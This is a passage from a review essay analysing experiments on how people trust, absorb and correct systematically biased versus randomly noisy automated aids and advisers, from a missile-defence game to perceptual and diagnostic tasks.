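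The agent moved a crosshair to where it calculated that a shot would meet a missile, but only the participant could fire. The participant could also take over the crosshair at any time with a game controller. Each shot travelled to the chosen point and exploded, destroying any missile within 45 pixels. Participants could see where each explosion fell relative to the missile, so they had immediate feedback on the size and direction of a miss. Unlike the users in an earlier threat-assessment study, they were not told how the agents erred.

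Each participant played alone first, and then with each of five agents in an order that varied between participants. A session with an agent had three 90-second rounds, with 22 missiles in the easy round, 45 in the medium one and 90 in the hard one. After every round, participants rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11, and after every session they completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire.

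Two agents, Alpha and Beta, had a constant offset in their aim. The offset was diagonal, for example always above and to the right of the target, and the experimenters chose its direction at random for each participant. Gamma and Delta had no offset, and their aim only scattered around the target. One agent of each kind performed well and the other badly. The fifth agent, Epsilon, aimed perfectly.

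The published accounts disagree about which agents performed better. The method sections of both papers name Beta and Delta as the high performers, hitting about 70 per cent of missiles when playing alone, and Alpha and Gamma as the low performers, hitting about 30 per cent. Almost everything else indicates the opposite. The 2020 paper describes Alpha and Gamma as the agents with low scatter and explains that more scatter worsens aim. Its results section calls them the high performers, and participants did far better with them. Daronnat's thesis repeats the contradictory sentence from the method sections, but its summary table lists a systematic agent at 70 per cent, a systematic one at 30, a random one at 70 and a random one at 30, which fits the order from Alpha to Delta. Alpha and Gamma were therefore the better pair, and the method sections reverse the pairs.

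In the table, recall is the share of incoming missiles destroyed, and precision is the number destroyed per shot fired. Time in control is the number of seconds the participant spent moving the crosshair in each 90-second round.

| Measure | Playing alone | Better pair: biased | Better pair: random | Worse pair: biased | Worse pair: random | Perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
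| Precision | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Time in control (seconds) | 25.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 24.2 | 27.7 | 1.0 |
| Trust (1 to 11) | – | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.16 | 2.17 | 10.6 |
| Workload (0 to 21) | – | 9.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 4.8 |

Within the better pair, the biased agent did better on every measure. Participants using it destroyed ten more missiles in every hundred, spent half as long in control, trusted the agent more and reported less workload. All these differences were statistically significant. By the usual convention, the effects on recall, control and trust were large (more than 0.8 standard deviations) and the effect on workload was medium (about 0.6).

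With the worse pair, by contrast, participants trusted both agents equally little and destroyed slightly fewer missiles with either than when they played alone. Practice should, if anything, have improved their performance with the agents, because they had always played alone first. They moved the crosshair themselves for about as long as when they had no agent, which suggests that they largely ignored the help. Workload was lower with the biased agent, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the difference was only just significant.

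### How far the advantage extends

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that systematic biases are preferable to random variance in imperfect automation, but their results support this for only one of the two pairs of agents. They later report a main effect of predictability on trust, meaning that participants trusted the biased agents more when the good and bad agents were pooled. The pooled figure is misleading, because the biased agent had a 1.5-point advantage in the better pair and none in the worse. The statistics are also puzzling because they show a much stronger effect on trust for predictability than for reliability, even though average trust was almost five points higher in the better pair than in the worse, and less than one point higher for the biased agents than for the random ones.

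Ratings of predictability in Daronnat's thesis help to explain why the worse pair showed no advantage. Participants rated how far they agreed that the agent was very unpredictable. In the better pair, they gave the biased agent 3.3 and the random one 4.2. In the worse pair, they gave the biased agent 5.8 and the random one 5.5, so they did not see the biased agent as more predictable. The ratings varied more with how well the agent performed than with whether its errors were biased or random.

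One likely reason is that the worse biased agent had a lot of scatter as well as an offset. Estimating a noisy aid's bias takes many cases, and these participants had four and a half minutes, during which they mostly steered for themselves, so they had little chance to learn that an agent's misses were all off in the same direction. An operator who rejects a poor aid early may therefore never discover that part of its error was correctable.

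The thesis recommends, among other things, that designers can prioritise transparency and consistency over reliability. This experiment does not support prioritising consistency over reliability. Participants gave the consistent but inaccurate agent a trust rating of 2.2 and the inconsistent but more accurate agent 6.3, and they destroyed more missiles with the more accurate agent. Consistency helped only when the agent was better at the task than the participant.

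### Whether the agents were equally good

The advantage in the better pair depends on the two agents having been equally good without help. Daronnat and colleagues checked this by letting the agents play by themselves and comparing their recall with t-tests. They found no significant differences and treated each pair as matched. But a non-significant result can also mean that there were too few simulated sessions to detect a real difference.

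The papers don't report the number of simulated sessions, which affects how large a difference between agents could go undetected. For a rough calculation, suppose each agent hits about 70 per cent of the 157 missiles in a full session, and each shot succeeds or fails independently. With three simulated sessions per agent, a gap of up to about 8 percentage points in recall would go undetected. With ten sessions, the limit would be about 3 points. The advantage to be explained is 10 points, so an imperfect match could account for a good part of it or hardly any. An equivalence test would have been more convincing, because the experimenters would have chosen the largest difference they could tolerate and then shown that the real one was smaller.

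Some participants may also have had extra practice with the bias. The experimenters chose the direction of the offset at random at the start of the experiment, apparently once per participant. If so, both biased agents missed in the same direction for each participant, and what participants learned from the poor agent would have helped them with the good one. They could not have learned anything comparable from one random agent that would help with the other.

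### Correction or a forgiving target

The biased agents also had random scatter, so the experiment compares bias plus noise with noise alone. The size of the offset is therefore crucial, but Daronnat and colleagues don't report it. They write that the bias affected only how the agents aimed and that scatter alone determined performance. If this is literally true, the offset must have been small compared with the blast radius.

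In a simple model, a shot succeeds if it explodes within 45 pixels of the missile, and the scatter is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 29 pixels along each axis. An unbiased agent then hits 70 per cent of the time, and adding a 10-pixel offset lowers this to 68 per cent. Correcting the offset would therefore gain a participant about 2 percentage points, so it could not produce an advantage of 10.

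Correction could produce that advantage only if the biased agent's offset was larger and its scatter correspondingly smaller. Under the same assumptions, an agent with an offset of 20 pixels and a scatter of 25 hits 70 per cent, as does one with an offset of 30 and a scatter of 19. Cancelling the offset would raise their hit rates to 80 and 94 per cent respectively. Participants reached 82 per cent with the biased agent, which they could have done by cancelling all of an offset of about 20 pixels or a little over a quarter of a 30-pixel offset.

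Shorter time in control doesn't show which of these happened. Daronnat and colleagues interpret it as greater reliance, but participants have to take control of the crosshair to correct the agent's aim. Someone who adjusted every shot by the same 30 pixels would use the agent for nearly all of the aiming and still accumulate time in control. Correction therefore counts as a lack of reliance, as it does in measures based on closeness to an aid's output.

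The nudges could have been very short. Participants had an average of 52 missiles in a round, so 5.3 seconds of control is about a tenth of a second per missile. The crosshair could move 80 pixels in that time, enough for a small correction to every shot. But the 5.3 seconds is equally consistent with participants leaving most shots alone, because the blast was wide enough to reach the target despite the offset, and taking over for a few seconds on the rest.

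The blast's tolerance for error can't be the whole explanation if the agents were matched, because both would have hit about 70 per cent without intervention and the tolerance would have helped them equally. Participants reached 72 per cent with the random agent and 82 per cent with the biased one, even though they intervened for half as long with the biased agent. This is consistent with quick, well-directed corrections. The results therefore suggest that participants corrected some of the bias, but only if the agents were closely matched and the offset was large enough to be worth correcting.

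A record of where participants fired would better show whether they were correcting for the agent's bias. If they were, their shots should have landed away from the agent's aim by a steady amount in the direction opposite to its bias, and the shift should have grown as they learned. Daronnat and colleagues logged how far the crosshair travelled under each party's control, but their published analysis of reliance uses only time, and they suggest counting corrections in future work. The averages over the three rounds do not show learning either, because each round was harder than the one before, so any improvement with practice cannot be separated from the effect of rising difficulty.

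The higher trust in the biased agent also has two possible explanations. Participants may have valued its consistency, or they may have trusted it more because they hit more missiles with it. Across all the agents, trust rose with recall (a correlation of 0.61) and fell with time in control (−0.80). These correlations mostly reflect the large difference between good and bad agents, and they can't distinguish between the two explanations. That would require an experiment in which both agents performed equally well on their own, participants did equally well with each, and only the pattern of error differed.

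## Biased and noisy algorithms in perceptual judgement

Players in the missile game saw where every shot exploded, so they could learn how an agent's aim was off. Someone who judges a picture with an algorithm's help may never learn the right answer. They can then only compare the algorithm's answer with their own. In two series of experiments, people in roughly this position mostly failed to correct for the algorithm's bias, and their own judgement moved towards it.

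### Sad and happy faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested 1,401 people online across all their experiments. In the first task, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a graded series of 50, running from sad to happy, so each set had a correct answer, which was "sad" for half of the sets. Fifty people who did the task alone were right 63 per cent of the time and answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time, slightly too often.

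Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on those people's 5,000 answers. It classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad, a much larger bias than the one in its training data. Noise in the answers seems to have caused the increase. When a network was trained on correct labels, 3 per cent of which had been switched to create a small bias, its bias was exactly 3 percentage points. A network trained on random labels with the same small bias classified every set as sad, because always giving the more common answer is the best way to match labels that carry no other information.

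The network trained on people's answers was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the people themselves. These figures imply that it called about 81 per cent of the sad sets sad, but also 49 per cent of the happy ones. Its "happy" answers were therefore right 73 per cent of the time and its "sad" answers only 62 per cent. An operator who understood the bias could have corrected for it by giving more weight to "happy" answers than to "sad" ones.

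A new group of 50 people judged 150 sets of faces alone and then 300 with the network. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 33 per cent of disagreements. More importantly, their first answers also shifted. "Sad" made up 49.9 per cent of first answers at baseline and 56.3 per cent with the network, rising from 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 per cent in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they can't have been copying it and must have learned to see the faces as sadder, or at least to report them that way.

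Three more groups of 50 did the same task with a different source of answers, a different description of the source, or both. The human answers came from people who had studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. These people called 55 per cent of sets sad.

| Source of the answers | Description given to participants | Changed answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers (points) |
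|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 (not significant) |

Whether participants changed their answers depended more on what they were told about the source of the advice than on the actual source, but the actual source had the larger effect on how much their own bias increased. Participants who saw human answers labelled as an AI's changed their answers almost as often as those who saw the real network's answers, yet their own bias rose by less than half as much. Measuring reliance only by how often people changed their answers would have shown no real difference between these two groups.

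### Moving dots and equal average error

The face task has no noisy but unbiased algorithm for comparison. Glickman and Sharot included one in a second task, making it similar to the comparison between the two range finders. On each trial, 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage that moved from left to right. They did 30 trials alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms, and the order of the algorithms varied between participants.

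The accurate algorithm always gave the true percentage. The biased one overestimated it by 0 to 49 points, with an average of 25.0. The noisy one added normally distributed noise to the true percentage, with an average absolute error of 25.3. Copying either of the last two would therefore produce about the same absolute error. Their squared errors would also be close if the biased algorithm's errors were spread evenly over their range. However, the biased algorithm's overestimates varied in size, and because the scale stops at 100, there was little room for a large one when most of the dots were moving right.

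Participants first made their own estimate. They then chose how much weight to give it and how much to give the algorithm, whose answer they could not yet see. The algorithm's answer then appeared for two seconds. Glickman and Sharot do not mention showing participants the true percentage at any point. The table gives the results for participants' initial estimates.

| Measure (percentage points) | Alone | With the accurate algorithm | With the biased algorithm | With the noisy algorithm |
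|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average bias | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Participants' average absolute error | 15.0 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The biased algorithm significantly raised participants' bias, by 2 points compared with working alone, while the noisy one had no significant effect. The difference between the two was significant but small (a quarter of a standard deviation). Two points is about 8 per cent of the algorithm's own bias, so participants resisted most of it. The effect was larger with longer exposure. Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their bias averaged 5 points, growing by about a point per block.

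Participants absorbed the algorithm's bias, but their average error was no higher than when they worked alone, because a shift of 2 points is small when single estimates are typically off by 15. Someone who checked only their average error would miss the bias. It would become noticeable only when they added up or averaged many estimates.

The biased algorithm's errors were spread evenly from 0 to 49, so subtracting 25 from each of its answers would have cut its average error to about 12 points, lower than the participants' own average error by eye. But participants could not make this correction directly. Their final answer was a weighted average of their own estimate and the algorithm's, and they had to set the weights without seeing the algorithm's number. They could offset the bias only by lowering their own estimate in advance, and on average they raised it. The experiment is therefore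 good evidence that bias can pass from an algorithm to a person, but weaker evidence that people cannot correct for an algorithm's bias, since few participants would have thought of such an indirect method.

### Awareness of the influence

At the end of the dot task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased and noisy ones, which they rated about the same. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the biased algorithm had increased participants' bias by as much as the accurate one had improved their accuracy, and conclude that people were unaware of how strongly the biased algorithm affected them.

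This conclusion depends on comparing a change in bias with a change in accuracy, two different quantities. Glickman and Sharot put them on a common scale in two ways and found no significant difference with either. One way was to divide the change in each participant's bias by their initial bias. Initial bias was close to zero on average, so the result must have been unstable for many participants. The question about influence was also ambiguous, because a participant who had given the biased algorithm little weight in the final answers could truthfully report little influence even if their own estimates had drifted.

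The simpler finding is more secure. Participants' estimates drifted towards the biased algorithm and not towards the noisy one, but when asked, they reported no clear difference between the two. Operators who can't tell that their judgement has shifted have no reason to correct it.

### Why a consistent error is easy to learn

Glickman and Sharot explain the drift in terms of signal and noise. An algorithm that applies the same rule to every case tends to give less noisy answers than people do, so any pattern in its answers is easier to pick up, even when the pattern is wrong.

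A simple learning rule illustrates the difference between bias and noise. Suppose that after every trial participants move their own judgement 1 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's answer. If that answer is always 25 points higher than theirs would have been without the algorithm, every step is upwards, and their estimates rise by about 6.5 points over 30 trials. If the algorithm is noisy but unbiased, the upward and downward steps mostly cancel. The same rule would make people more accurate when they work with an accurate algorithm, because it pulls any bias of their own towards zero. That matches the improvement in the dot task, which was 1.6 points over one block and averaged 3.6 points in a separate group that had five blocks.

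People learn from feedback in much the same way. In the dot task, the algorithm's answer appeared just after the participant's own, when a training exercise might have shown the true answer. Participants seem to have treated it as a partial substitute for the true answer. This was reasonable, because they had no outside measurement and the experimenters had introduced the algorithm as one trained to perform the task. Glickman and Sharot similarly argue that learning from an AI can be perfectly rational if people believe it is better than they are.

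However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of noise. In the face task, the network was more biased than the human source and presumably less noisy, so either difference could explain why participants absorbed more bias from it. In the dot task, the noisy algorithm had no bias for participants to absorb. A direct test would give people two algorithms with the same bias but different amounts of noise. If the explanation is right, people should absorb more bias from the less noisy algorithm, whose bias is also easier to correct.

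Glickman and Sharot found a similar drift outside perception. They showed 50 people pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in which 85 per cent of the managers were white men. Participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs, and they picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. The task has no correct answer, so the result is further evidence that algorithms influence judgement, but it does not help to compare the effects of bias and noise.

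### Errors that continued after the aid had gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used an easier task and then took the aid away. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and for the other half, a majority of light cells did. A practice phase ensured that everyone could apply the rule. The aid was a label above the picture that read "positive" or "negative".

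The aid was right on 50 of 60 pictures. It was always wrong on the other ten, which had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. This looks like the kind of error that Bansal and colleagues studied, in which the AI fails on a recognisable class of cases. A constant bias would also produce this pattern. An aid that always overestimated the share of dark cells by 15 percentage points would read 40 per cent as 55 and get those pictures wrong, but it would read 30 per cent as 45 and get those right. In effect, the aid's threshold between healthy and diseased was in the wrong place.

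In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the aid misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten pictures, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In the second, 199 people recruited online judged the 60 pictures with or without the aid, and then everyone judged 25 more without it. The people who had used the aid kept making its errors. They also tended to extend these errors to five new pictures that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so could not be classified by the rule. They put 2.9 of these in the category the aid had favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used it.

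A third experiment reversed the order for half of its 197 participants, who did the task alone before doing it with the aid. Vicente and Matute expected this to protect them better from the aid's errors, but it did not. These participants' error rate on the critical pictures rose from 7 per cent alone to 37 per cent with the aid.

The same laboratory has since replicated the after-effect twice. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested 86 medical students, who might be expected to take a diagnosis more seriously. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, included a group that used the aid without a warning about its errors. The table gives error rates on the pictures that the aid always got wrong.

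| Experiment | With the aid | Never aided, same phase | After the aid was removed | Never aided, same phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment of 2023 | 35% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment of 2023 | 37% | 7% | 33% | – |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment of 2026, no warning | 35% | 4% | 24% | 6% |

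The results agree closely, but they are not independent replications because they come from one task and an overlapping group of researchers. Glickman and Sharot's experiments give more independent support, since a different laboratory found a similar drift with different tasks. None of these tissue experiments includes an aid that makes the same number of errors at random, so they show that people absorb a systematic error, but not that it does more harm than a random one.

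The averages conceal large differences between people. In the second experiment of 2023, the mean error rate was 35 per cent, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Many participants must therefore have copied few or none of the aid's errors, while others copied most of them. Perhaps hardly any operators follow the bad advice at close to the average rate of about a third.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Vicente and Matute describe a long-term influence, but participants judged the unaided pictures straight after the aided ones, in a task that took online participants about 14 minutes in the later experiments. They suggest that participants may have needed time to start examining the pictures carefully again, or may have learned a new dividing line from the aid. The spread to evenly balanced pictures favours the second explanation, since careful examination could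 not settle those. In most of the experiments, though, errors fell once the aid was removed, which suggests that some participants had relied on the label without changing their minds about the rule.

### Noticing errors without correcting for them

Many participants noticed that the aid was wrong, so unnoticed errors do not fully explain these results. In the second of the 2023 experiments, 58 per cent of the aided group said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81 per cent of participants in the third.

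In the first experiment of Vicente and Matute (2026), one group received no information about the aid's accuracy. Afterwards, this group estimated that 22 per cent of the aid's recommendations had been wrong; the true figure was 17 per cent. They still misjudged 29 per cent of the pictures on which the aid was wrong. Knowing an aid's error rate helps an operator decide how much weight to give it overall, and an operator who knows only that it is right five times in six should probably give it a fair amount. But to correct the aid, the operator has to know which cases it gets wrong and in which direction.

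The problem did not show in trust ratings either. After the task, the medical students who had used the biased aid rated AI advice in healthcare as no less trustworthy than the control group did. Within the aided group, students who had made more of the same errors as the aid found it more helpful (a correlation of 0.74) and more accurate (0.51). Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a positive attitude to AI makes people over-rely on it. Over-reliance could equally produce the positive attitude, because without feedback, someone who has adopted the aid's dividing line will check its answers against that line and judge them correct. The correlations were close to zero in the third experiment of 2023, so the link is not firm.

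If absorption does work like this, trust might hold up under a constant bias because the operator has come to share the error, leaving no disagreement to lower their trust. That is less reassuring than Lee and See's suggestion that the operator may have learned to allow for the error.

### Conditions that differed from the aiming task

The results of the missile game suggest that players corrected some of a good agent's bias. That game differs from these tasks in several ways, any of which could matter.

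The difficulty of the judgement is one explanation, though it can't be the whole one. People had only half a second for the faces and one second for the dots, so they had good reason to doubt what they saw. The tissue pictures were much easier. Participants who never had the aid got nearly all of the critical ones right, so the aided participants could have too. But the aid's coloured label was conspicuous, while the picture took some effort to examine. Participants followed the aid's bad advice more often as they gained experience with it, which suggests that they were looking at the pictures less. However, all the aid's errors were on pictures close to the dividing line, so we don't know whether people would have followed advice that was obviously wrong.

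Belief that the algorithm is superior is the only one of these conditions that any experimenters varied directly. In the face task, participants deferred to the network roughly twice as often when it was called an AI as when it was called another person, and their own bias also grew faster. But participants who thought they were seeing another person's answers still picked up some of the network's bias, so believing that the algorithm is superior strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it.

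Feedback is probably more important. The missile game gave it after every shot, whereas Vicente and colleagues state that their participants received none in either phase, and the dot task offered only the algorithm's own number. The lack of feedback is less of an excuse in the tissue task, because participants knew the rule and could have checked any label against the picture. A third of the time when the label was wrong, they did not check it or did not believe what they saw. Feedback might have corrected them by attaching a consequence to each error as well as by informing them, and only experiments that vary feedback directly can settle how much it helps.

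## Correcting for a source known to be biased

An operator who has checked an instrument against the truth can know which way it errs before relying on it, unlike the people who judged the tissue pictures. In a March 2025 preprint, *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran put 200 online participants in roughly this position.

### Art agencies with a constant bias

Participants managed an imaginary art gallery. On each trial they chose one of two paintings, and a copy of it went to auction. Each painting had an average price between $17 and $29, and individual sales varied around it with a standard deviation of $1. An art agency then estimated what the copy had sold for. Some agencies overestimated by $3 on average, some underestimated by $3, and some were right on average. All had the same random error, with a standard deviation of $3. A biased agency's mean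 squared error was therefore 18, twice that of an unbiased one, and fully correcting for the bias would have made its estimates as useful as an unbiased agency's.

The experimenters warned participants that an agency might overestimate or underestimate prices because of the kind of art it usually dealt with. Participants had to learn from experience which agencies did so, and by how much. Each of six rounds introduced two new agencies. In the first 24 trials of a round, participants saw the true sale price followed by one agency's estimate, which gave them 12 comparisons per agency. The experimenters set each agency's errors in these trials to average exactly −$3, $0 or +$3. In the next 48 trials, with new paintings, participants saw only the estimates, although their bonus still depended on the true prices.

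Vidal-Perez and colleagues compare participants with someone who corrects by the full $3. An ideal Bayesian learner, who combines prior expectations with evidence using the rules of probability, would correct by slightly less. If this learner expected biases to average zero and to vary about as much as they really did, it would correct by about $2.67 after 12 comparisons averaging $3. By the later rounds, a learner who had worked out that there were only three sizes of bias would correct by almost exactly $3.

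Participants corrected for much less than the full bias. Vidal-Perez and colleagues inferred the corrections from participants' choices by fitting a model in which people subtract some amount from each agency's estimate and then move their valuation of the painting towards the result. Compared with their treatment of unbiased agencies, participants on average took $1.90 off the overestimates and added $0.95 to the underestimates. These averages are imprecise, but the 95 per cent intervals implied by the reported tests, about $1.00 to $2.80 for the overestimates and $0.10 to $1.80 for the underestimates, both exclude full correction.

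The table shows one sale in the model. A copy sells for $25, and the agency's random error is +$1. The participant previously valued the painting at $23 and, for illustration, moves halfway towards the corrected estimate.

| Step | Overestimating agency | Underestimating agency |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's estimate | $29.00 | $23.00 |
| Estimate after the ideal correction | $26.00 | $26.00 |
| Estimate after the typical correction | $27.10 | $23.95 |
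| New valuation, ideal | $24.50 | $24.50 |
| New valuation, typical | $25.05 | $23.48 |

The ideal correction produces the same valuation whichever agency reported the sale, but the typical one leaves the two valuations $1.57 apart, compared with $3 with no correction. A partial correction still removes much of the squared error that the bias causes. Taking $1.90 off a $3 bias removes 87 per cent of it, and taking off $0.95 removes 53 per cent.

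Participants' choices show the same pattern without the model. People tend to choose a painting again after hearing that it sold well. Participants did this more often after hearing from an overestimating agency than from an unbiased one, so some of the bias still affected their choices. But when the stated price was the same, they repeated the choice more often if an underestimating agency had reported it, so they were also correcting for the agency's bias.

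Participants also seem to have corrected the biased agencies' estimates instead of discounting them. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted a separate learning rate for each kind of agency, the rates did not differ significantly. Participants moved about as far towards a biased agency's corrected estimate as towards an unbiased agency's estimate. This is the clearest evidence so far that people can subtract a source's bias, even if they subtract too little.

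### A biased news station

Correcting for a bias can also be harder than subtracting a fixed amount. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether a blue or a green policy was better for an imaginary planet. A news station presented the votes of five experts. When blue was better, each expert at the biased station chose blue with a probability of 0.9. When green was better, each chose at random. A narrow majority for blue was therefore a sign that green was better. If three of the five experts chose blue, the probability that blue was better was only 19 per cent. At an unbiased station whose experts were right three times in four, the same vote would have meant a probability of 75 per cent.

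After 28 trials with full feedback, 123 participants on average treated a three-to-two vote for blue at the biased station as almost uninformative, with confidence close to 50 per cent. This correction was in the right direction but well short of the ideal. Most participants responded to this station much as they did to unbiased ones, and a minority accounted for much of the shift. In a second experiment, 111 people received noisy feedback from another panel of experts instead of the true answer, and Schulz and colleagues found no significant correction.

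Participants trusted the biased station less than the helpful one but more than a station whose experts always voted at random. This may not reflect a preference for bias over noise, because someone who followed the majority would be right about 75 per cent of the time with the biased station and 50 per cent with the random one.

### Why the correction falls short

Some participants in the gallery task had not learned which way an agency erred. Vidal-Perez and colleagues asked 188 participants to classify each agency as estimating above, below or around the true price. They classified about 70 per cent of the biased agencies correctly, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. If people had corrected fully for every bias they recognised and ignored the rest, the average correction would have been about $2.10. Failure to recognise the bias could therefore explain much of the shortfall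 for overestimates, but not for underestimates. People who distinguished the agencies better corrected more, although the correlation was modest (0.29). The shortfall remained after the analysis accounted for what each participant believed about each agency.

The effort of correction may have contributed. Participants chose the better painting 6.5 percentage points less often in the first phase, when they could see the true prices, than in the second, when they couldn't. They apparently focused on the agencies in the first phase and so learned less about the paintings. Those whose learning about paintings sped up most afterwards were also better at telling the agencies apart.

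Correcting for the biases also gained participants very little. Each agency reported on all the paintings, so its bias raised or lowered every valuation alike and mostly cancelled when participants compared two paintings. In simulations, people who ignored the biases and concentrated on the paintings from the start chose correctly about 2 percentage points more often overall. A participant who sensed this had good reason not to correct fully. However, participants kept putting effort into learning the biases through all six rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reluctance to make an effort. The decisive test would be to repeat the experiment with a task in which participants lose money if they leave a bias uncorrected.

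Anchoring is another possible explanation. People who adjust a number they have been given often stop too early, so a participant who sees $29 might start there and adjust down only to $27. This would produce partial corrections in both directions, as the experiment found, but so would poor memory for the size of the bias or a cautious estimate of it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling participants that an agency reads exactly $3 high. Participants who anchor should still correct too little, whereas those who were only unsure of the bias should subtract the full $3. Vidal-Perez and colleagues did not include this condition, so their data are consistent with anchoring but do not specifically support it.

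Better evidence that people tend to treat what a source tells them as true comes from other tasks. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 140 people in which every source was labelled with the probability that it was correct. Participants saw six coloured squares, each a source's prediction that the answer was red or blue, and then chose a colour. Although the instructions carefully explained that they should ignore squares labelled 50 per cent, participants leaned towards the colour of those squares in all five experiments. They also made less use of sources that were usually wrong than of equally informative ones that were usually right. A red square labelled 35 per cent is as good a reason to choose blue as a blue square labelled 65 per cent, but it had a clearly weaker effect.

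Both results fit a general tendency to follow whatever a source displays. Difficulty in reversing a prediction could explain the second result but not the first, since a source that is right 50 per cent of the time needs no reversal. Anchoring on a number can't explain either, because the prediction was a colour. Participants had some awareness of this tendency, as those whom Ota and colleagues asked to rate how much a source had influenced each choice could report the influence of useless sources. In a doctoral thesis covering three studies, Razi also found that people keep learning from information explicitly marked as false.

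In a milder version of this tendency, people initially expect sources to be accurate, and evidence gradually weakens that expectation. By fitting such an expectation to their participants, Schulz and colleagues estimated that people began by assuming a station's experts were right about 60 to 68 per cent of the time. In the gallery task, an ideal learner would correct by only $1.90 if they initially expected agencies' biases to have a standard deviation of about $1.14, and by only $0.95 if they expected one of about $0.59. These are strong expectations of accuracy for people who had just read a warning about bias, but they are not absurd. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that a longer first phase might overcome them.

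Reluctance to discount welcome news is the explanation that fits the data worst. It predicts that participants would correct overestimates less than underestimates, because a high price is good news about the painting they chose. Instead, they corrected overestimates by $0.95 more, although the difference was not significant. The reported test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from $0.56 less correction for overestimates to $2.46 more, so the data are compatible with only a small effect in the predicted direction.

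The same researchers did find a preference for good news when sources lied at random. In Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026), *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants chose between two slot machines and heard whether they had won from agents who told the truth 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time. They learned relatively more from reports of wins than of losses, especially when the agents were less truthful. Perhaps random lying makes wishful thinking easier, because any single report of a win might be true. An agency that reads $3 high overstates good and bad sales by the same amount on average, which gives people less of an excuse to believe the good reports.

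Of these explanations, the most likely main causes seem to be that participants only partly gave up their expectation of accuracy and that they did not recognise some of the biases. The small benefit of correcting probably contributed too. The experiments do not settle what role, if any, anchoring played.

### Suspicion of an accurate source

Incomplete correction also affected how participants judged the unbiased agencies. By the end of the second phase, they tended to classify an unbiased agency as erring in the opposite direction from its partner, for example as underestimating when the partner overestimated. They had shown no significant tendency to do this after the first phase, when the true prices were available.

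Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose that the leftover bias causes this. A participant who corrects too little for the overestimating agency comes to value the paintings too highly. The unbiased agency's estimates then seem low, and the participant can either value the paintings less or decide that the agency underestimates. A later version of the paper, *Under-Correction of Biased Information Results in Distorted Beliefs*, calls this "dual learning", in which people reduce the mismatch by adjusting their beliefs about both the source and what it reports on. Simulations reproduced the effect, although a tendency to see two sources as opposites might also contribute.

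An operator who alternates between two range finders could make the same mistake. If one reads 10 metres long and the operator subtracts only 5, their estimates of distance will drift upwards, and the accurate instrument will begin to seem short. The operator may then start correcting the accurate instrument instead of using its readings to detect the remaining 5-metre bias in the other. Recognition of the biased agencies also declined during the second phase, so a correction learned from a few early comparisons may not last without further ones.

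### Advisers and AI systems with biased confidence

Many human and artificial advisers state how confident they are, and this confidence can also be biased. An adviser is overconfident if their stated confidence averages 80 per cent but only 70 per cent of their answers are correct. Operators can again correct for this by subtracting the bias, here from the stated confidence, which does not change the accuracy of the answers.

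*Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers?* applies this idea to human advisers. Participants first watched two fictitious people perform a categorisation task, one with well-calibrated confidence and one with biased confidence. They then did a similar task themselves and could take advice from only one of the two on each trial. Suppose the biased adviser is overconfident and says they are 85 per cent sure, but is right only 70 per cent of the time when this sure, while the calibrated adviser is 75 per cent sure. Someone who goes by stated confidence will choose the overconfident adviser, while someone who has learned to correct for the bias will choose the calibrated one. The hypothesis is that people learn to make this correction by watching the advisers.

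Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of bias in an AI system's stated confidence. Participants decided whether a photograph came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. People working alone were right 65 per cent of the time. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

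In the first experiment, 126 participants judged ten practice photographs without feedback, rated their trust, and then judged 30 more. In the second, another 126 people were told before practice that their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether each practice answer was right and how accurate the AI had been overall. Participants in neither experiment received feedback on the final 30 photographs. In the table, misuse means following the AI when it was wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it was right. These rates are most useful for comparing groups.

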